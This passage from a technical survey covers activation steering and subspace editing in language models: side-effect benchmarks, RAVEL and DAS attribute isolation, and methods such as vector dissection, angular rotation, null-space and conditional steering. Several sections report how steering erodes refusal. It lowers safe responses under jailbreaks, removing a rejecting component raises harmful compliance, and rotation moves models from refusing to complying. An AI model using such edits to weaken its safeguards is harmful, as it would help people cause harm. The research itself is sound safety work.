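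| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Siu and colleagues added up the squared changes and found that harmful ones made up 84% of the total. The main exception was honesty, where most of the change from steering refusal was an improvement.

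Steering refusal affected bias four times as much as steering bias affected refusal, which resembles the asymmetry that Sharma and colleagues found. However, the best refusal edits achieved more than half of the possible change in two of the three models, whereas the bias edits achieved less than a fifth. A weak edit will usually have weak side effects, so the comparison doesn't show that bias is better isolated inside the network.

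The averages also hide large differences between models. Side effects on social behaviours and normative judgement (moral and political questions) exceeded 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B but were about 5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering refusal made Llama much worse on explicit bias and moral judgement but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all experiments, the largest political shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right, and the worst declines were 76% for a social behaviour and 26% for moral judgement.

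To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divide an edit's effectiveness by its entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the edit closes, so raising a score from 80% to 84% counts as 20%. For bias, the ratios were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, ablated | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Difference in means, reset to a baseline level | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
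| Difference in means, added | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Main axis of variation, added | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| Main axis of random differences, added at several layers | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

A negative ratio means the edit made bias worse. The last method had the best ratio in Gemma and Qwen and the worst in Llama. A high ratio can also come from an edit that changes very little.

Two methods aimed at the same behaviour can have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama in two ways, by adding a difference in means and by adding the main axis of variation. The first made the model contradict supplied documents more often, and the second made it do so less often.

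Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt's activation resembled those for the target behaviour. For refusal, this kept most of the intended effect and reduced the side effects. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias resemble ordinary prompts, so the method often applied the edit when it shouldn't have. They suggest that superposition may cause the side effects but say they haven't tested this. Their scores for social behaviours are also rough, since each is based on about 110 prompts and another language model's judgements.

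### Trading one bias for another

Social bias is hard to control selectively because it covers many separate behaviours. Siu and colleagues measure implicit bias by how often a model relies on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, and explicit bias by whether it agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups. When they steered Qwen-2.5-7B conditionally, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods that improved the model's answers to moral dilemmas increased both kinds of bias.

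Researchers were using steering to reduce social bias before this benchmark. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is a case study of doing so by clamping dictionary entries in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight steering vectors, each for one kind of bias, such as age, gender or race. After tuning each vector separately, they improved scores on a standard bias test by 12.8% on average. This is good evidence that steering can reduce bias, but scores could improve on average even if the gender vector made age bias worse. Checking for this would require measuring each vector's effect on each kind of bias, as in a cross-effect matrix.

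An edit can also lower a bias score without acting on bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering in pretrained models with steering in fine-tuned models, which have received further training. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, and aggregate scores did not show the difference. The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours share them. If that is right, steering may be least precise in the models people use, nearly all of which are fine-tuned.

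### Over-refusal as a test of specificity

Many evaluations check for side effects by measuring whether a steered model still writes fluently and answers general questions. These tests don't measure whether an edit meant to reduce over-refusal also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests. A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An edit that affected only over-refusal would make the model answer such requests and leave its refusal of harmful ones unchanged.

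Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four models. They checked general ability, refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. One method was designed to protect refusal. It finds a direction for over-refusal and another for refusing harmful requests, and makes the first orthogonal to the second before editing. The table shows its results before and after steering, in per cent:

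| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safe responses, plain harmful requests | Safe responses, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

With jailbreaks, the edit reduced safe responses in every model, although the first three columns of results alone would suggest that it was specific. The other four methods also reduced safe responses, with losses of 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of method and model. The researchers had given those methods examples of correct refusal too, so the failure doesn't come from ignoring refusal when building the vector.

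Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak moves the activation for a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie. If so, an edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will also affect disguised harmful requests. Their evidence is a two-dimensional picture of activations at one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, which supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. A jailbreak may also change the gradient of refusal, so an edit orthogonal to that gradient on plain requests may not be orthogonal to it on disguised ones.

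The same problem occurs outside refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied document rather than their own memory when the two conflicted. The steered models still answered accurately from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often.

### How many dimensions refusal occupies

An edit may also fail to be selective because it covers too few of the directions that matter for its target, or too many that matter for other things. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as more directions are used, up to t, and then levels off. Control here means that adding the directions brings out the behaviour, removing them suppresses it, and the text stays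 coherent in both cases.

One study compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Safety refusal is the model's trained response to harmful requests. In general refusal, an instruction tells the model to decline every request, even a harmless question about nuclear physics. One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models, and using more directions added little. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, so calling safety refusal "one-dimensional" doesn't mean that only one direction can control it.

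Removing five directions was not enough to control general refusal. It hardly suppressed refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusal but also made the text less coherent, perhaps because the directions served more general abilities. The two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically, so similar outputs are a poor guide to whether one edit will control both.

Sharma and colleagues got stronger effects from two directions than from one, which seems to conflict with these results. But they subtract the average contrast before looking for directions, which can discard the part that all refusals share. Their planes describe how refusals differ between requests, whereas a single direction for safety refusal can capture what the refusals have in common. The number of dimensions therefore depends on how researchers define the behaviour and build the subspace, as well as on the network.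 Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each setting.

Removing the directions for safety refusal had little effect on general refusal. An evaluator who only tests whether a steered model refuses when told to could therefore miss a large drop in its refusal of harmful requests.

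## Changing one fact about a city: finding a subspace that isolates an attribute

An edit to refusal is hard to score because the result depends on what counts as refusal. Edits to facts about cities are easier to score because a city's country, language and continent have known answers. For example, a researcher can check whether an edit changes a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from questions like these, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

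The tests used Llama-2-7B and 2,800 entities. Without an edit, the model answered at least 94% of the questions about them correctly, so most wrong answers after an edit come from the edit. The attributes are facts, not goals, but selective control has the same requirement.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention sets part of a network's activation on one input to the value it has on another. Suppose the model is processing "Paris is in the country of". The researcher also runs it on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". Part of that activation then replaces the matching part at the last token of "Paris", and the rest of the network runs as usual. If the rows of a matrix W are orthogonal directions of length one, swapping the subspace they span gives

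h_new = h_Paris + WᵀW(h_Tokyo − h_Paris).

This clamps the activation along several directions at once, using values from a real input. Those values occur naturally, but their combination with the rest of the Paris activation may not. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they copied the values of the maze agent's cheese channels from one maze to another.

### Why one score is not enough

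The Cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to the other city's value. The Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values, averaged over those attributes. RAVEL's overall score is the mean of the two. Here are four possible outcomes of an edit aimed at the country of Paris, with Tokyo as the other city:

| Edit | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
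|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | French | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swap the whole activation | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partly selective | Japan | French | Asia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fully selective | Japan | French | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An edit can get a perfect Isolation score by doing nothing or a perfect Cause score by swapping everything. The overall score can also mislead, because an edit that does nothing can still score 50%.

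A perfect score also requires the model to place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. If the model infers the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent too. A low Isolation score would then result from how the model represents these attributes, and a better method would not raise it. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model.

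### Learning a rotated subspace

Looking for an attribute in single coordinates of the activation is the simplest approach, but it fails if the network stores attributes along other axes. Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores country along (0.6, 0.8) and language along (0.8, −0.6), with a value of 1 on both for Paris and −1 on both for Tokyo. Paris is then at (1.4, 0.2) and Tokyo at (−1.4, −0.2). Replacing Paris's first coordinate with Tokyo's changes both attributes, because it moves Paris to (−1.4, 0.2), where country is −0.68 and language is −1.24. Replacing Paris's component along (0.6, 0.8) with Tokyo's moves it to (0.2, −1.4), where country is −1 and language is still 1.

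Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses training to search for such a rotated subspace. It starts from random orthogonal directions, swaps activations along them, and, with the model's weights frozen, adjusts the directions so that the model is more likely to output the other city's value.

Plain DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version adds a penalty for disturbing other attributes. With three attributes, the loss for the Paris example is

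L = −log P(Japan) − ½[log P(French) + log P(Europe)],

where each P is the probability of that answer to the matching question after the swap. If the swap gives Japan a probability of 90%, French 10% and Europe 20%, the first term is only 0.11, so plain DAS would find little to improve. The second term is 1.96, and the multi-task version would keep searching. Like any method trained on a list, it protects only the attributes on the list.

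### How the methods compare

Huang and colleagues compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap: principal components (the axes along which activations vary most), entries of a sparse autoencoder, a subspace found by linear probes, and a trained mask that selects single coordinates. The middle columns below show results for the country attribute on cities held out of training. The last two columns show the overall score averaged across all five entity types. All figures are percentages.

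| What the method swaps | Cause, country | Isolation, country | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE entries | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Single coordinates | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Single coordinates, multi-task | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
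| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Plain DAS was the best at changing the country but the worst at leaving other attributes alone. Adding the multi-task penalty lowered its Cause score by 18 points and raised its Isolation score by 53. Making no edit would score close to 50 overall, so the SAE and the probes did no better than that.

The multi-task method sometimes preserved other attributes because its edits had little effect. For the past tense of new verbs, it scored 88.4% on Isolation but only 1.2% on Cause. Plain DAS had the opposite problem there, scoring 11.9% on Isolation and 92.0% on Cause.

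No method trained with labels or interventions could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore one of the hardest tests in the benchmark. The layer also matters. With multi-task DAS, Isolation for country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an edit in an early layer would have disturbed other attributes more.

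### Results since 2024

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the test on newer models. The answer should change for half of its questions and stay the same for the rest, so making no edit scores about 50%, as before. At the best layer, DAS scored 67% for country in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. Masks over single coordinates scored 65% and 59%, and masks over SAE entries scored 56% and 57%. DAS scored much higher for continent, at 85% and 83%. Across the benchmark's tasks, SAE entries were no better than ordinary coordinates.

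*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) trained more than 200 SAEs and used RAVEL as one of eight tests. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, separated attributes best. In an ordinary SAE, the entry for a broad concept can fail to activate when a narrower entry applies. For example, the "mammal" entry may not activate on "pig" because the "pig" entry already covers it. Similarly, a "France" entry could keep the "Europe" entry from activating on Paris, and swapping the "Europe" entry would then fail to change Paris's continent.

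The highest scores come from *HyperDAS* (2025), in which Sun, Huang and colleagues trained a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses both the tokens and the subspace to swap. With Llama3-8B, it scored 84.7% overall, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. On cities it raised Cause from 55.8% to 70.8% and Isolation from 77.9% to 93.9%, but it needed about 2.4 times as much computation. These figures don't directly measure progress since 2024 because the target model is different.

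A subspace can also score well on average while failing to control the attribute it is meant to isolate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B, and only 14.3% of held-out swaps gave the right result. Li and colleagues then grouped the cities by which swaps worked. Swaps were about 98% accurate within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but mostly failed between languages. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the language unchanged, so success there is weak evidence that the subspace represents language. Li and colleagues conclude that the method had isolated language by collapsing most of the information about it. There was some sign of this in the original benchmark, where the multi-task subspace for language had an Isolation of 90.3% but a Cause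 of only 20.0% on new prompts.

### Why activations alone don't reveal the right axes

Principal components and SAEs learn their directions from activations, without attribute labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone can't identify the independent factors that generated it. There are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet the new variables have the same joint distribution as the originals. Someone who has only the data therefore can't tell the factors from the mixtures.

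Two factors are enough to show this. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance, because rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape. So for any process that generates data from z₁ and z₂, another generates identical data from u₁ and u₂. For other continuous distributions, the proof works by stretching each factor into a normal one, rotating, and then undoing the stretch.

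The theorem assumes independent factors, but a city's attributes are far from independent. This makes the problem harder in practice, because a method may have few examples of cities that share a language but not a country, or the reverse.

Labels can resolve the ambiguity, since anyone who knows z₁ for enough examples can recover it as (u₁ + u₂)/√2. But a probe trained on labels finds information that can be decoded, which may differ from what the network uses. In RAVEL, linear classifiers decoded nearly every attribute perfectly from new prompts about familiar entities, but swapping the probe subspace scored 50.9%.

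Interventions provide the missing evidence by showing which answers change when a direction changes. DAS works this way, but it needs the attributes and the desired answers in advance. A developer who wants to remove an unexpected goal may have neither.

Sparsity helps if most factors are usually zero. When only one of two factors is active at a time, the points form a cross along the two axes. A 45-degree rotation would make both coordinates non-zero at every point, so a method that penalizes active coordinates will recover the original axes. Cities don't fit this assumption well, because many of their factors are active together. Tokyo has a country, a language and a continent at once, and an SAE can use fewer entries by merging "in Japan" with "speaks Japanese". Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one entry. Their SAEs did best on RAVEL with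 more than 400 active entries per token, well above the usual 20 to 200.

### Could training create the effect it finds?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that because DAS searches for directions that produce a desired answer, it may find one that works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records the country, with −1 for France and 1 for Japan, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate can change the model's answer, but it is 0 for every city. Swapping either coordinate alone between Paris and a Japanese city leaves the answer unchanged. Swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 moves Paris from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the answer. This happens because the direction combines both coordinates, so the difference between countries in the first changes the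 value of the second.

Testing on new cities wouldn't expose this, because the swap would work on them too. A better check is to remove the part of the subspace that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. In the example, this would leave only the second coordinate, which is 0 for both Paris and Tokyo, so the swap would have no effect.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

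Another result suggests that DAS can't produce arbitrary effects. Mueller and colleagues used it to look for a variable that records whether an addition such as 17 + 25 carries a one. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, the same as swapping the whole activation.

The worry grows as the search becomes more flexible. Sun and colleagues hid the question's attribute from their second network, which could otherwise have learned to edit only when the question was about the target. They also required each token to exchange activations with at most one other during testing. Even so, their best version often takes the country from the last token of one city's name and inserts it at the second-last token of the other's. They say a concept should intuitively be taken from and inserted at the same location. A version that enforced this scored 76.9%, less than a point above multi-task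 DAS, so most of the method's advantage over multi-task DAS depends on letting the locations differ.

An artificial route might still be useful for control if it were selective, but it would be harder to trust in new situations because it depends on activations the network doesn't normally produce.

### Are single neurons cleaner than they looked?

Researchers train new sets of directions partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), his new explanation is that the neuron detects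 a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing in InceptionV1's later layers to its architecture rather than to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

He makes a similar case for language models, estimating that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in another work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

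*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, also reports that few neurons matter at any moment. One Qwen model it studied sends each token to selected subnetworks. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those subnetworks, the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%.

That result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family), but the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. According to the news report, Christopher Potts, one of RAVEL's creators, called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand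 under 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

RAVEL and Cammarata mean different things by "neuron", so RAVEL's modest scores for single coordinates don't count against Cammarata. RAVEL swaps coordinates of the activation that passes between layers. The Goodfire work concerns hidden units inside each layer, where a nonlinear function acts on every unit separately. Because of that function, rotating the units' values would change what the network computes, so the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem is less of a problem for these units.

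If most of these units do have a single function, a researcher could start from the network's own parts instead of training a new dictionary, and could predict an edit's side effects from what each part does. Many of those side effects would remain, though. A neuron that responds to anything European has one clear function, but the model could use it for questions about country, language and continent. The ring attractor in the fifteen-task network also had a clear function, and damaging it impaired every task that stored an angle there.

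## Removing unwanted components from a steering vector

If one part of a steering vector causes its side effects, a researcher may be able to remove that part and use the rest. This matters most for a difference in means, which contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of examples used to compute it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a vector for happiness that also made a model comply with harmful requests. The paper's method, Steering Vector Dissection, splits a vector into parts, identifies what each part does, and removes the unwanted ones.

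### Splitting a vector into parts

One of their vectors was meant to push a model towards harmful content. The positive examples were prompts and responses that a safety dataset rates as most harmful, and the negative examples were ones it rates as safe. The dissection has four steps:

1. For each token in the harmful responses, find the token in a batch of safe responses whose activation is most similar.
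2. Subtract the second activation from the first. Because the two tokens are probably alike, this cancels much of the information about the tokens themselves and leaves the difference in context.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 entries, about four of which are active for each difference, and it can add entries together but not subtract them.
4. Steer the model along each entry's direction and have a language model describe how the responses change. Keep the directions that are relevant, have the described effect on new prompts, and don't duplicate one another.

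The autoencoder learns from differences between individual tokens, so its entries might not add up to the difference in means. Hiramatsu and colleagues checked this and found that the reconstructed vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. They ran the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers each, and also decomposed a medical vector built from biomedical questions and general instructions.

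At the later layer of Qwen, the medical vector had four usable parts, which led the model to write about cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. To measure how consistent each effect was, the researchers steered the model on 128 general instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each response, and computed the average similarity between those names. The whole vector scored 0.205 and its parts averaged 0.329. The parts were more consistent in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the eighth, the whole vector was already narrowly about cyberattacks.

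The parts also had distinguishable effects. One part's effects on different prompts were much more similar to each other than the effects of two different parts were. This is better evidence that the parts are separate than a low cosine between them would be, because orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, as Yap's vectors for autonomy and tool use may have.

Some of the consistency comes from the filter, which keeps only directions that reliably do what their description predicts. When the researchers put randomly chosen differences through the same filter, most averages of the directions that passed also beat the whole vector. But only 13 random directions passed across the eight combinations, compared with 36 from the autoencoder. The autoencoder's way of splitting a vector also isn't unique. A second training run found similar but not identical parts, and an autoencoder with 128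 entries found 33 usable parts in a vector where one with 16 entries had found seven.

### Removing refusal from a harmful vector

At both layers of both models, the harmful vector contained at least one part that made the model reject requests, for example by calling them illegal. Perhaps the examples introduced this part along with the harmful content because discussions of harmful activities often mention that the activities are illegal.

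The researchers applied projection ablation to the vector itself, removing its component along the rejecting part, and then stretched the result back to the original length. They measured the result with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how far a model's answers help with harmful requests, from 0 to 1:

| Model and layer | No steering | Whole vector | Rejecting part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
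| Qwen2.5-7B, earlier | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, later | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, earlier | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The whole vector barely increased compliance and slightly reduced it in three cases. Removing one part raised the score sixfold at the earlier layer of both models. A second training run also produced clear gains only at the earlier layers. The results also depended on how the researchers split the vector. When they replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of variation, the highest score in the table fell from 0.352 to 0.107.

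These results are good evidence that the rejecting part had been counteracting the rest of the vector, but stretching the vector back to its original length also strengthens everything that remains. If the cosine between the vector and the rejecting part were 0.6, the other parts would become 25% stronger. The edits were also very large, since at the earlier layers the vector was as long as an average activation. StrongREJECT measures only the behaviour the researchers wanted to change, so the experiment shows that removing a part can make a vector more effective, but not that it reduces side effects.

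### Giving each trait its own coordinate

Removing components from one vector doesn't help when a researcher wants to control two traits whose vectors are similar. Suppose the vectors for traits A and B are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation starts at (0, 0), and we want to clamp its projection on A's vector to 1 and on B's to −1. Clamping A moves the activation to (1, 0). Clamping B then moves it to (−0.44, −1.08), where the projection on A's vector is −0.44, lower than it was before either edit.

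Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, avoid this by changing coordinates. They write the activation as

h = r + z_A u_A + z_B u_B,

where u_A and u_B are the steering vectors and r is the part of the activation orthogonal to both. They then set z_A and z_B directly. In the example, setting them to 1 and −1 puts the activation at (0.2, −0.6), whichever comes first. The method leaves r unchanged, and setting one coordinate never alters the other.

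However, the method protects coordinates, and a behaviour may depend on something else. At (0.2, −0.6), the activation's projection on A's vector is only 0.2, so if the gradient of behaviour A points along that vector, the behaviour has risen by 0.2 rather than 1. The method also requires that no steering vector be a linear combination of the others. It therefore can't give every feature its own coordinate in a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions, as Shi and colleagues describe.

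Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. The vectors for those two traits have a cosine of 0.87. For ten combinations of strongly correlated traits, they measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the steering strength for the other. The average variation was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the new coordinates. With ordinary clamping, it was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second. Those two figures average 0.67, so the new coordinates didn't reduce total interference compared with ordinary clamping. Their advantage is that the order of the edits doesn't affect the result.

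### Warmth without sycophancy

The researchers' main example is a chatbot for psychotherapy, which should be warm towards patients but shouldn't agree with everything they say. They built one vector for sycophancy and another for warmth, then subtracted the first and added the second. The table gives scores for the two traits in per cent:

| Edit | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
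| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, new coordinates with clamping | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the model's warmth by 35 points, while adding the warmth vector had almost no effect on sycophancy. Using the new coordinates recovered 12 more points of warmth than plain addition did, at the same level of sycophancy. But even the best combination left the model much less warm than it was without steering, although one of the two edits was meant to increase warmth.

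Ogasawara and colleagues think the link between the traits is partly intrinsic, and that some examples a language model wrote to show only one trait showed both. When they plotted the activations along the two vectors, the region for warm but non-sycophantic responses was almost empty, even in the new coordinates. Adjusting the two vectors can't supply the missing examples. A dataset that separated the traits would need many responses that comfort users while disagreeing with them, as well as cold responses that flatter them. The researchers expect more progress from better datasets, or from models that represent the traits more distinctly, than from another linear method at a single layer.

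### Rotating within a plane

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and the right strength varies between layers because activations tend to get longer in later ones. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate the activation instead. They choose a plane with two orthogonal axes, b₁ and b₂. The first is a difference-in-means direction for refusal. The second comes from the main way in which the refusal direction varies from layer to layer. If p is the part of the activation that lies in this plane, the edit is

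h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂),

where θ is the angle the researcher wants. If p is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an angle of 0° turns it into (5, 0) and 180° turns it into (−5, 0).

The edit preserves the activation's length and its component orthogonal to the plane, but loses its original angle within the plane. For example, (4, 3) would end up at the same points as (3, 4). The rotation will therefore disturb any other behaviour that depends on that angle.

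Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations of six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps. Over a full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. The angles in between changed the kind of response as well as the strength of the refusal. Asked for a hoax website that would cause panic, one model refused at 20°, gave a hedged answer at 100°, complied at 200°, and offered to help with a responsible website at 300°. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

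Scores on six small tests of general ability mostly stayed close to normal at every angle, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on all six between 160° and 280°. Both 3-billion-parameter models also wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and the Qwen model sometimes inserted refusals in Chinese into its answers to English prompts. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have more unrelated features in the plane. They got more coherent text by rotating only activations with a positive projection on the refusal direction. The ability tests would not have detected a change in a trait such as sycophancy, so they provide little evidence about side effects on other behaviours.

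### Leaving harmless activations alone

Another approach protects a set of inputs instead of a set of directions. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted a model to refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In place of a fixed vector, they add Δh, where Δ is a matrix, so the edit depends on the activation. They require

ΔH = 0,

where each column of H is the activation for one harmless prompt. Every row of Δ must then lie in the null space of H, the set of directions along which all the harmless activations have a projection of zero. Within that limit, they choose Δ by regression so that it turns the activations for harmful prompts into the usual refusal vector.

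For example, suppose the harmless activations are (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and a typical harmful one is (2, 1). The matrix can multiply the refusal vector by the activation's second coordinate, which adds the whole vector to the harmful activation and nothing to the harmless ones.

A new harmless prompt at (2, 0.3) would still receive 30% of the vector, because the guarantee covers only the sampled activations and their linear combinations. Sampling more prompts widens the protection but shrinks the null space. Once the harmless activations span the layer's whole activation space, no direction is left for the edit, and the researcher has to use directions along which those activations vary only a little. A jailbreak that moves a harmful request's activation to (2, 0.2), close to the harmless ones, would also reduce the push towards refusal to a fifth of its intended strength.

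In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, their method made models refuse a wide range of jailbreaks more reliably than other steering methods did, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The activations for harmless prompts generally stayed in place as the steering strength increased. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that take images as well as text.

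The constraint does not prevent side effects on inputs that the edit changes. For a harmful request, the edit still applies the ordinary refusal vector, including any unwanted components. A researcher using this method to suppress a goal could protect the agent's activations when it pursues only other goals, but not when it pursues them together with the suppressed goal.

### Steering only when a condition holds

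A simpler way to protect inputs is to switch the edit on and off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a behaviour vector v that changes what the model does and a condition vector c that detects when to apply it. The edit is

h′ = h + f·αv,

where f is 1 if the activation is similar enough to its own projection on c, and 0 otherwise. Once the condition holds, the method adds v at every later step of the response. A researcher can also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse if a prompt contains either hate speech or adult content.

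To build a condition that detects harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a random harmless instruction, and searched for the layer and threshold that worked best. With the refusal vector always on, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. When the vector was applied only to prompts that met the condition, the model answered that question, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country, and still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide.

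Conditional steering has no side effects when its condition is off, which none of the other methods can guarantee. Its weakness is the detector. Sheng and colleagues object that researchers choose the detector's thresholds by trial and error, without a theory that predicts when they will work. The poor results of conditional steering for bias in SteeringSafety are consistent with this concern.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that measures how well the examples used to build the edit cover a new prompt. The edit keeps its full strength up to a chosen level of unfamiliarity, then weakens steadily, and stops if the prompt is less familiar than every reference example. This should prevent unpredictable effects in new situations, but the edit would also fail to suppress an unwanted goal that an agent pursued in an unfamiliar way.

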